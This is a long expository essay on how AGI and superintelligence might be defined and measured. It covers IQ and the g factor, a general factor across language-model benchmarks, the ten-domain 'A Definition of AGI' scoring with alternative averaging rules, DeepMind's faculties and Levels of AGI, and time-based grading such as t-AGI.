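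An IQ score is useful because it reflects more than skill at the puzzles in the test. Scores on different mental tests are correlated, which led the psychologist Charles Spearman to propose the g factor in 1904. According to Gottfredson (2011), in *Intelligence*, his rival Louis Thurstone argued for seven separate abilities but eventually conceded that g ran through all of them. In Krakauer's summary of later research, one factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores on a battery of tests. Different batteries give values of g that correlate above 0.95, and g is a strong predictor of job performance, education and health.

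IQ still predicts any one person's other abilities only loosely. Suppose an IQ score correlates at 0.5 with some other ability. People with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above the mean, will average one standard deviation above the mean in the other ability, which is the 84th percentile. About one in eight of them will be below the median in it. People with an IQ of 160 will average two standard deviations above the mean, which is the 98th percentile, and only about one in a hundred will be as exceptional in the other ability as in IQ. So even among humans, a very high IQ does not guarantee top expertise in most fields.

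The correlations may be even weaker among high-IQ people. Detterman and Daniel reported in the title of a 1989 study, cited in Detterman (1994), that mental tests correlate most highly in low-IQ groups. If so, g is least informative about the people a high-IQ reference would use.

Psychologists also disagree about what g is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and some have proposed that it is the efficiency of the nervous system. Others accept the correlations but deny that they have a single cause. On one such account, each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, and scores correlate because the samples overlap. On either view, inferring other abilities from puzzle scores depends on things people share, such as similar brains and a similar course of development, and a machine may have neither.

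### IQ tests given to machines

Some AI researchers have wanted to make doing well on these tests the goal of the field. Hernández-Orallo describes one such programme, Psychometric AI. Its founders, Bringsjord and Schimanski, counted an agent as intelligent if and only if it excels at all established, validated tests of intelligence.

Sanghi and Dowe showed that a good IQ test score can mean little. They wrote a program of about 960 lines that used keywords to identify each question's type, then applied a rule for that type. For number sequences, it checked for common patterns, such as adding or multiplying by a fixed amount. For questions about missing letters, it searched a word list. The program averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average.

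The program's makers helped it by reformatting most of the questions first. When it could not handle a question with n options, such as a picture puzzle, they gave it 1/n of a point, which is what guessing would earn on average. Twenty such questions with five options each would add four points. The most telling result is the spread of its scores, from 59 on one test to 112.5 on another. If both tests use the modern scale, the program was at about the 80th percentile of people on one and in the bottom 0.5% on the other. IQ tests are supposed to measure the same thing, and a person's scores would rarely differ so much, so the program's average of 96 does not describe a stable ability.

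After IBM's program Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, Detterman (2011), in *A challenge to Watson*, offered to construct a unique battery of tests that would give a computer an IQ score. The challenge had two levels. At the first, programmers could give the computer data and organising algorithms after they knew what kinds of test to expect. At the second, they had to provide all the algorithms beforehand. Only a computer that passed the second level could count as "truly intelligent", and Detterman doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon.

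Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that the 2003 program had in a sense already done so, though probably only at the first level. The program was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester. They expected that psychologists could easily write a battery it would fail, but that programmers would then improve the program and the psychologists would have to write a harder battery. The result would resemble a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors, which separates people from current machines without necessarily measuring intelligence.

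Their deeper objection is that test-makers define a question's difficulty by how few people solve it, and this ordering need not hold for machines. A programmer can build a machine that solves the hard questions and fails the easy ones. There is also no natural population of machines in which to measure difficulty afresh, since a machine can behave in any way that someone can program. The correlations found in people do not carry over to machines either. Completing a series is strongly related to g in people, yet simple programs do it well. Hernández-Orallo had earlier helped to devise the C-test, a test of letter sequences on which people's results correlated strongly with their IQs. The small program from 2003 scored slightly better than people on that test too.

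This is a strong argument against inferring general ability from an IQ score alone. A machine with a high score may still have general ability, but one would have to test its other abilities directly to find out, and the IQ score would then add little information.

The later record of machine IQs is no easier to interpret. Gizmag reported that most programs for non-verbal IQ tests scored below 100 until Claes Strannegård of the University of Gothenburg and his colleagues wrote a better one. According to The Aperiodical, they believed it could score at least 150. In 2015, MIT Technology Review reported in a headline that an advanced AI system had matched a four-year-old child. These results came from different systems and different tests, so they do not form a single series or show that machines had become less intelligent.

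The way a test-taker receives questions and gives answers also affects the score. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose slow means of communication would have severely hindered him on a conventional intelligence test. With machines, the format can also make a test too easy. Sanghi and Dowe worried that describing a picture puzzle in symbols might do too much of the work for the program. Anyone who types out a description of a visual puzzle for a chatbot faces the same problem.

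Language models add the problem of contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Hernández-Orallo notes that academic and professional IQ tests are kept secret so that people cannot practise on them. The free tests that are easiest to give a chatbot are not secret. Suppose people average 20 right answers on a 40-question test, with a standard deviation of 5. A model that can solve half of all unfamiliar questions should get 20 right, for an IQ of 100. If it has memorised the answers to half the test, it gets those 20 right and solves 10 of the other 20, for a total of 30 and an IQ of 130.

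A tester can avoid contamination by writing new questions, but people have to take the new test before anyone can convert a model's answers into an IQ. A secret professional test already has human results to compare against. However, sending its questions to a model that runs on a company's computers reveals them to the company, so the test may no longer be secret when the next model takes it.

### A general factor among AI models

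There are now enough language models to study as a group, even if machines may lack a natural population. Krakauer treated the models as people and benchmarks as the mental tests they took. He gathered published scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. His table contains only 246 of the 546 possible scores.

He then applied principal component analysis, which puts all the benchmarks on a common scale and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The share of that variation it captures shows how well one number can summarise the results. If every pair of five benchmarks has correlation r, the share is (1 + 4r)/5, which is 20% if the benchmarks are unrelated and 100% if they rank the models identically.

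All 28 correlations among the eight benchmarks with enough data were positive, and they averaged 0.82. Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. Among those models, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.88 between each pair of benchmarks. For five human tests, a share of 50%, the middle of the usual range, would be equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.38. Language models therefore appear to have a stronger general factor than people do.

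Much of that strength comes from differences in the models' release dates. Newer models tend to beat older ones at everything, so testing models from several years together is like testing children of all ages together. The older children would do better on every test, producing a large general factor that mostly reflected age. IQ tests avoid this by comparing people only with others their own age. Krakauer made a similar correction by predicting each model's scores from its release date and analysing what remained. The general factor then accounted for 77%, which is still above the human range.

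He also analysed models from particular periods separately.

| Models analysed on the five core benchmarks | Number of models | Variation due to the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 90% |
| All, with the time trend removed | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

Krakauer calls the drop from 92% to 77% a real divergence. In his account, developers all began by training larger models on more data, and later started to specialise. On four of the benchmarks, the share fell further, to 64%, among models released after September 2024, but there were only four such models. He treats that result as descriptive, and his statistical tests did not confirm a second factor in any data set large enough to test.

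His tests show that a general factor was present in both periods, but a comparison of two groups of seven models is weak evidence that it weakened. Rising scores could also explain the apparent weakening. The average rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, and scores near the top of a benchmark differ less from one another. Chance differences then make up more of the variation, so correlations can fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

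Krakauer also subtracted the general factor and correlated the scores that remained. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that improving one capability comes at the expense of another. The negative average is weak evidence for this, because the method nearly guarantees it. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the general factor, so after subtraction each model's five remaining scores must add up to nearly zero. Five quantities with the same spread that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −1/4. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with advanced science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests two families of skill.

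Ilić and Gignac, in a study that Krakauer discusses, used a far larger sample of 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. They preferred to call this factor achievement, meaning what a system has learned, because they found little evidence that the models could reason about unfamiliar problems.

So a limited inference carries over to machines. If a language model leads its contemporaries on four of these benchmarks, it will probably do well on the fifth. But all five are written tests with fairly short tasks, so they cannot show whether the factor extends to managing a project for a month. The result also does not justify assigning IQs to machines, because an IQ ranks a model among people, while Krakauer's factor describes how models differ from one another. A program that is not a language model, such as the one from 2003, belongs to neither population.

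### The case for a high-IQ reference

A high-IQ reference still has advantages. Many people who have never heard of a 90th-percentile professional have some idea of what an IQ of 145 means. A single person can also meet it. About 11 million people in the world should have an IQ of 145 or more (8 billion ÷ 740), whereas nobody is the top expert in every field. Amodei's laureate shares this second advantage on the weaker reading, but an IQ figure defines a group from which a researcher can recruit.

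A definition can keep these advantages by using IQ only to choose the people. A tester could recruit 200 adults who had scored at least 145 on a supervised IQ test, give them and the machine the same new tasks with the same time to learn, and set the pass mark for each task at the group's median. The machine would not receive an IQ score, so it would not matter that the correlations found in humans fail for machines.

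The tester would still have to specify the group's schooling, culture, tools and pay. A person with an IQ of 145 who left school at 16 and one with a doctorate in physics will perform very differently on many tasks. The tester would also need a rule for combining results across tasks, since few members of even this group would reach its median on every task. The group would also be expensive to assemble. Finding 200 such people by testing adults at random would mean testing about 148,000, or about 8,800 if the cutoff were lowered to 130.

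## A profile of human mental abilities

Some definitions list mental abilities instead of tasks, because tasks are endless but the abilities people use to do them may be few enough to test one by one. The most detailed such definition is *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors. They define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult", and they test for this in ten domains worth ten points each. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scores 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%.

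### From human abilities to ten domains

The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider the best-validated model of human cognition. The theory arranges abilities in three layers: the g factor at the top, broad abilities such as working memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, such as how many digits a person can repeat after hearing them once. Psychologists arrived at these groups through factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at repeating digits are also good at repeating words, for example, the two tests will be grouped together.

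The psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, had earlier listed 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the definition drops six physical or sensory ones, apparently smell, touch, the sense of movement, motor skill, motor speed and reaction speed. The definition also merges general with specialist knowledge and splits long-term memory into storage and retrieval, so ten remain.

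| Domain (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
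| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voices, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, the definition's website still listed only these two models, so no 2026 system had an official score. Hendrycks and colleagues invite others to grade systems and publish their own estimates.

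### How a system earns points

Each domain consists of narrower abilities with their own points and pass marks. In on-the-spot reasoning, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs are worth two points each, planning and adaptation one each, and induction four. The induction test uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of shapes. Two of the four points are for puzzles described in words and two for puzzles shown as pictures. In each format, a system gets no points below the human median, one point from the 50th percentile up to the 90th, and two at the 90th or above.

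Other pass marks come from school exams and AI benchmarks. A system earns both science points by getting top grades in two of the Advanced Placement subjects of physics, chemistry and biology. American pupils take these exams for university credit, and a top grade often puts a pupil at or above the 80th percentile of those who sit the exam. Full marks also require similar results in social science and history, as well as multivariable calculus. Few well-educated adults could manage all this, so the pass marks are much stricter than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100% describes someone who has mastered everything in the battery, not a typical graduate.

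Testers switch off search and other external tools for many of the tests. One memory storage test, for example, is whether a system can recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Developers often get around weak storage by giving a model a database to search or a very long context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They object that long contexts take a lot of computation and do not scale to weeks of accumulated work, and that searching a database is no substitute for learning from experience.

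The boundary between an ability and a workaround is hard to draw. "A Definition of AGI" would accept a memory module that continually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. It also does not count writing out reasoning before answering as a workaround, although this uses a model's fluent writing to make up for weak reasoning. A system that looks up a client's preferences in a database might recall them for years and still score zero for memory storage, because the database counts as a workaround. That score is reasonable for comparing the model's memory with a person's, but it could mislead someone deciding whether to use the system.

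### Means and bottlenecks

The total is an arithmetic mean, so a high score in one domain can offset a low score in another. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero in long-term memory storage, and that this "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. They recommend reporting the ten domain scores as well as the total.

A geometric mean would give that system 0%. It multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores, penalizes low scores more. The strictest rule uses only the lowest score. The table shows how the results change as storage improves and the other nine domains stay at 100%.

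| Storage score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 50% |

The geometric mean jumps by 63 points when storage rises from 0% to 1%, a difference that few tests could detect reliably.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes averaging over a range of rules. All of them belong to one family, the generalised means:

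((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati's measure averages the result over all p from −1 to 1. For the system with nine perfect scores and a zero, it comes to about 36%.

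| Model | Arithmetic mean | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

The 58% comes from an earlier version of the definition. GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0%, because its storage score is zero, but it appears as 16% because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep a single zero from making the whole result zero. A floor of 1% would be just as defensible and would raise the geometric mean to about 39%. Fourati's measure is also very sensitive to early improvement. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for storage and is otherwise the same. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher, but its score on Fourati's measure would more than double, to roughly 55%.

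The same approach gives stranger results inside a domain. Fourati recalculates GPT-5's reasoning score with a weighted geometric mean, and it falls from 70% to 19%. The other tests explain part of the fall, and the rest comes from a zero on a card-sorting test in which the sorting rule changes without warning. That test is worth one of the battery's 100 points. If the calculation used a true zero instead of the tiny number, the domain score would be zero, and so would the total.

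As evidence for the measure, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, both closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is likewise close to its 6% on a different reasoning benchmark. These matches are weak evidence because they cover only two models, each compared on a different benchmark, and because a percentage on any benchmark depends on how hard its makers made the questions.

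Fourati also argues that human abilities depend on one another, so a severe weakness in one limits the rest. But a profoundly deaf mathematician might score zero for auditory processing, and her general intelligence score would then be zero under the geometric mean. Fourati's principle that a general system needs adequate ability in every *essential* faculty is much more plausible, though it requires a separate argument about which faculties are essential. There is a strong case for storage, because anyone who forgets each day's work will struggle with a project that lasts for months, but a weak one for musical judgement, which is part of the auditory domain.

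### Equal weights are a choice

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally because they want to reward breadth and because nobody knows how much each ability matters in an AI system. They accept that other weights could be reasonable. Equal weighting is not entirely neutral, since the result depends on how abilities are divided into domains. If long-term memory were a single domain, as in McGrew's list, GPT-5 would score 55 out of 90, or 61%, with the same test results.

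The senses also carry a lot of weight in the score. A system that handled only text would lose 20 points for visual and auditory processing, eight for working memory and two for induction, so it could not score more than 70%. At least 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from handling images and sound. The reasoning score, which rose from zero to seven, is a better measure of how much the newer model's reasoning improved.

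Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that domains should be weighted by how central they are to intelligence. Speed, for example, matters less than the ability to retain information, because a slow system can still learn from its experience but one that retains nothing cannot. The paper's illustrative weights, informed by how strongly each ability correlates with the g factor in people, are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, and only 6% for speed. With these weights, GPT-4 would score 30% and GPT-5 64%.

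However, the proposal undermines its own argument. Storage gets a weight of just 7%, so the score of the system that is perfect everywhere else would rise from 90% to 93%. A weighted mean with modest weights can't make a missing ability disqualifying, because the other abilities still make up for it. A tester who thinks storage is indispensable needs to set a minimum score for it. Reynolds recommends publishing the equal-weight score beside the reweighted one, which would at least show how much the result depends on the choice of weights.

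The paper's other complaint is that a single test session cannot show whether an ability lasts. One proposed remedy is to retest a system under changed conditions, such as after a delay or without its usual tools, and correlate the new domain scores with the old. The correlation shows whether the profile keeps its shape, but a system whose scores all fell by half would count as perfectly stable. For a system with 100% in every domain, the correlation is undefined because the scores do not vary. Reynolds's separate index of durable learning is more useful. It measures how much of a tester's teaching the system retains in later sessions without outside help.

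### Objections to the human template

CHC theory describes how people differ from one another. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if some people have more of it than others. If every adult were equally good at noticing that a conversation had changed subject, no correlation would reveal that ability, however much people relied on it. A machine might lack it completely and still do well on a test battery inspired by the theory.

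Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. Their battery goes beyond conventional IQ tests by including questions about everyday common sense and memory for recent conversations. They also do not assume that correlations between human abilities hold for machines, so they treat a machine's result on reasoning puzzles as evidence of reasoning alone. Neither choice shows that the list of abilities is complete.

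A related worry is that a system could pass every test and still lack something that a twelve-year-old has. A child asked to pack only winter coats for a beach holiday would probably question the plan before starting, whereas a chatbot might produce an excellent packing list and agree that the plan was foolish only if someone asked. Part of this worry may come from a gap that Aguilera Briones identifies in the definition, which does not specify whether a system must also act without prompting or only perform well when prompted.

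The battery already shows that GPT-5 could not do two things most twelve-year-olds can: remember yesterday's conversation and adapt to an unannounced change of rule. GPT-5's profile therefore does not support the objection, though the objection would apply to a future system with full marks. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat passing a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient for having the ability, and they allow testers to substitute better tests as these appear. Someone can therefore write a test for any missing ability that a critic can describe. Without a description, there is no way to check whether the twelve-year-old has the ability either.

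### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues published another list of ten in March 2026. They drew on cognitive science and neuroscience as well as psychology, which helps with the problem of abilities that everyone shares, since an experiment can study a mental process even if people hardly differ in it. Eight of their faculties are basic:

- **perception**, taking in images, sound and text;
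- **generation**, producing text, speech, movements or computer commands;
- **attention**, focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions;
- **learning**, gaining knowledge and skills from experience or teaching;
- **memory**, storing and recalling information;
- **reasoning**, drawing valid conclusions;
- **metacognition**, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking;
- **executive functions**, such as planning, holding back a response and switching between approaches.

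The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. *A Definition of AGI* has no separate domain for attention, metacognition or social cognition, and spreads social skills across several domains. It does have a domain for speed, which Burnell and colleagues do not count as a faculty. They would measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They judge what a system can do, regardless of how it does it.

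Their protocol has three stages. First, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, isolate the faculty as far as possible, and stay private. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. Next, a large, representative sample of adults who finished secondary school does the same tasks. Finally, the testers calculate the system's percentile within this sample for each faculty, producing a profile of ten percentiles that are not combined into a total.

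Evaluators need to decide separately for each test whether to allow tools. Burnell and colleagues note that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the result measures its ability to search rather than its memory.

They describe two profiles that would be significant. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone. Both claims hold for each faculty separately but are weaker for all ten together. As with the ten correlated tasks in the earlier example, perhaps only 9% of people would be above the median on all ten. At the 99th percentile, up to a tenth of the sample could beat the system on at least one faculty, because a different 1% might be ahead on each.

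Leaving out a total score avoids the choice between averaging the ten faculties and letting the weakest limit the result, but testers face the same choice within each faculty. Memory includes knowledge of facts, memory for events and remembering to carry out a plan. If a tester averaged the tasks, a model with encyclopaedic knowledge and no memory of yesterday might still score above the human median for memory. The average could then hide the zero for storage that stands out in GPT-5's profile, although the score for the separate learning faculty might reflect some of the weakness. Burnell and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated statistical models could produce better faculty scores, and they want testers to report the uncertainty in each score. Publishing the results for the narrower abilities too would be a simpler way to keep such weaknesses visible.

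The paper contains profiles only of hypothetical systems, because many of the necessary tests do not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find the largest gaps in testing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many good benchmarks for the other faculties are public, so models may have trained on them. When Google DeepMind announced the framework, it also launched a competition on Kaggle, a website for data scientists, to build new tests. Even with these, researchers would need to show how each faculty affects practical work. A system that plans badly will presumably struggle with long projects, but Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that such links still need evidence, and they advise anyone deploying a system to also test it on the actual job.

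## Levels set by percentiles and by task length

Burnell and colleagues compare a system with people on ten faculties but give it no overall grade. An earlier Google DeepMind paper with several of the same authors does grade systems overall. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single threshold with a series of levels, much as engineers grade self-driving cars.

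### Six principles and five levels

Morris and colleagues compared nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, regardless of whether it thinks like a person or is conscious. It should cover performance as well as generality, because a model that attempts every kind of problem but is often wrong is of limited use. It should leave out physical tasks but include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. A system should qualify by passing the tests, even if nobody has deployed it, since legal or ethical concerns can keep a capable system out of use. The test tasks should resemble ones that people value in real life, even if these are harder to score. Finally, a definition should mark stages on the way to AGI as well as AGI itself.

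The levels of performance are as follows, with some of the systems that the paper assigns to each.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
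| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a test of written English compares the machine only with literate, fluent speakers. The lowest level compares it with unskilled people instead, which leaves a gap between that level and Competent. A program at the 40th percentile of professional translators falls short of Competent, but it is far better than an adult who never learned the language, so "somewhat better than an unskilled human" describes it badly.

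A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. One model can have different ratings for different tasks. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of 2023 Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. They want developers to publish these separate ratings.

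They also use the levels to classify rival definitions of AGI. The claim that language models are already AGI fits Emerging, many researchers' definitions fit Competent, and the OpenAI Charter's fits Exceptional. The last match is doubtful because an employer could gain by replacing a median worker with a machine that costs the same and performs at the 60th percentile. The Charter's "outperform humans" might therefore describe a Competent system just as well.

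### Where the reader has to supply a rule

A general system earns a level by reaching that level's percentile on "most cognitive tasks". Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks counts as most. They expect it to be "a very high percentage" but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are also uneven and people still count as generally intelligent. But they also write that one can assume a system has reached a level if it passes the majority of a suitable benchmark.

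The difference matters for the earlier system, whose eight percentiles run from 99 down to 10, if the reference group is skilled adults. When a rule requires a certain number of passes, one score determines the system's level. If the rule requires five passes, for example, that score is the fifth highest.

| Share of tasks required | Passes needed | Deciding percentile | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
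| At least half | 4 of 8 | 92 | Expert |
| More than half | 5 of 8 | 80 | Competent |
| At least three quarters | 6 of 8 | 60 | Competent |
| At least 90% | 8 of 8 | 10 | Emerging at most |

The same results thus put the system anywhere from Emerging to Expert. The paper gives the 90% rule as an example but expresses hesitation about setting such a figure. It also leaves open whether some tasks should be compulsory. It calls learning new skills a prerequisite for generality, so if that were the system's worst task, a strict reader might not classify the system as general at all.

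The top level has a different problem, because no tester can compare a machine with everyone. Burnell and colleagues point out that it is hard to quantify the uncertainty around the best score in a sample. Suppose a machine beats all 1,000 programmers in a random sample. If 0.3% of programmers were better than the machine, the sample would still miss them all about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). In a profession of a million, 0.3% is 3,000 people. This test can therefore support a claim to the Exceptional level but not to the Superhuman level.

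### Where current systems stand

The latest revision of the levels paper renames level 4, originally "Virtuoso", but still rates systems as of September 2023. It lists ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini as Emerging, and Competent AGI as "not yet achieved". Todd's early 2026 essay, *Do we already have AGI?*, cites this revision in arguing that AGI has not arrived, but a judgement about chatbots from 2023 is poor evidence for that claim.

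*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote after the earlier paper, describes current models as already superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough" to be AGI. It defines AGI as the median human level on most cognitive tasks and equates this with Competent AGI. But Competent AGI requires the median level of *skilled* adults, which can be far above that of people in general, as it is for translating a German contract.

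If today's models fall short of the median human on too many tasks, they also fall short of the median skilled adult, who is at least as good, so the verdict is the same for both groups. That verdict lacks a set of test results to support it, though Todd lists particular weaknesses. He thought nearly everyone could still outdo the models of early 2026 at running a project for longer than about two days, dealing with people who are trying to cheat them, and judging how sure they are of a statement. He also found the models expert at programming tasks several hours long.

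### Generality in degrees

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that the levels paper classifies systems only as narrow or general, whereas a regulator who wants to anticipate a system's effects needs to know how general it is. They propose five levels of generality, above a zero for systems that can do nothing.

| Level | What the system can do | Their examples |
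|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's driverless car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

The objection is a fair criticism of the table in the levels paper, but less so of the definition behind it. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. That range can be wider or narrower, but the table reduces it to two columns.

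The five levels recover some of it, but they set no pass mark for operating "successfully" in a domain. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet get the same grade, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit Claude 3.5 Sonnet with stronger reasoning. They record this on a separate scale for the complexity of a system's goals. G.3 is also very wide. If human thought divides into 40 domains, a system that handles two and one that handles 20 are both at G.3. One more domain would lift the second system to G.4, so the boundary depends on how someone divides the domains.

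A simpler fix is to report the share of tasks on which a system reaches each level. The system in the eight-task example is at least Competent on 75% of tasks, at least Expert on 50% and Exceptional on 12.5%. These figures show both breadth and performance, and can be published without deciding what "most" means. Readers who need a yes-or-no answer can apply their own rule.

### The human range as a unit of distance

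A machine barely better than the best person at everything would be Superhuman on the levels scale. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, requires a larger margin for superintelligence. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". According to Todd, the group's full definition requires the gap between the machine and the best humans to be "2x greater" than the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The natural reading of "2x greater" is twice as large, though it could literally mean three times as large.

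If the median professional scores m and the best human scores b, a superintelligence has to score at least b + 2(b − m). The formula works only if equal differences in score mean equal differences in ability, and the threshold can change with the choice of scale. Suppose the median professional takes eight hours to do a task and the best human takes two. A superintelligence would have to finish within 48 minutes if the score is tasks completed per hour, but within 7.5 minutes if the score is the logarithm of that rate.

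| What the tester measures | Median professional | Best human | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per task | 8 | 2 | −10 |
| Tasks per eight-hour day | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Doublings of the median professional's speed | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The requirement is impossible to meet if it is measured in hours. The machine has to finish in 48 minutes if the requirement is measured in tasks per day, and in seven and a half minutes if it is measured in doublings. Nothing in the definition makes one of these measures better than the others.

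Chess has a better scale, because a given difference in Elo rating always corresponds to the same expected result. If the median professional were rated 2,500 and the best human 2,850, a superintelligence would need a rating of 3,550. On average, the best human would score about 88% of the points against the median professional, and the machine would score about 98% against the best human. The scale extends beyond the human range because chess programs can play one another, but most professional work has no such contest.

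A test with a fixed maximum cannot measure how far a model exceeds the best people. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, measure a model's distance from the human average in standard deviations. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest with 15 questions, they give the human average as 6.24 and the standard deviation as 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the average, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25, or 2.29. No model can score more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average, because that is a perfect score, and some people also get all 15 right. With the human median at about 6 and the best at 15, a superintelligence would need a score of 33, which is more than twice the maximum.

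Harder questions would raise the maximum score, but to leave room for twice the human gap, the test would need many questions that no person can answer. Human results can't be used to measure how hard those questions are, because everyone fails them. Morris and Altman's group avoids this problem by capping every distance, for example at three standard deviations. The cap is sensible for comparing a model's strengths and weaknesses, but it excludes the range where a superintelligence would score.

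The unit also grows with the size of the profession. By the earlier figures, the best of 50 specialists is 2.2 standard deviations above the average and the best of a million is 4.9, so a superintelligence would have to be 6.6 standard deviations above the average in the small field and 14.7 in the large one. So the AI Futures definition gives a good enough sense of scale for a forecasting scenario, but outside games and similar contests an expert panel could not check whether a system met it.

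### Grading by the time a person has

Working time is easier to use as a unit than percentiles, since two hours is twice one hour in any profession. In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed grading AI systems by how long people have for a task. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task.

| t | Tasks at which the system must beat most experts |
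|---|---|
| One second | Recognising an object, seeing whether a sentence is grammatical |
| One minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up a fact |
| One hour | Sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient, writing a short article |
| One day | Negotiating a business deal, reviewing a scientific paper |
| One month | Supervising a large project, becoming proficient in a new field |
| One year | Almost everything |

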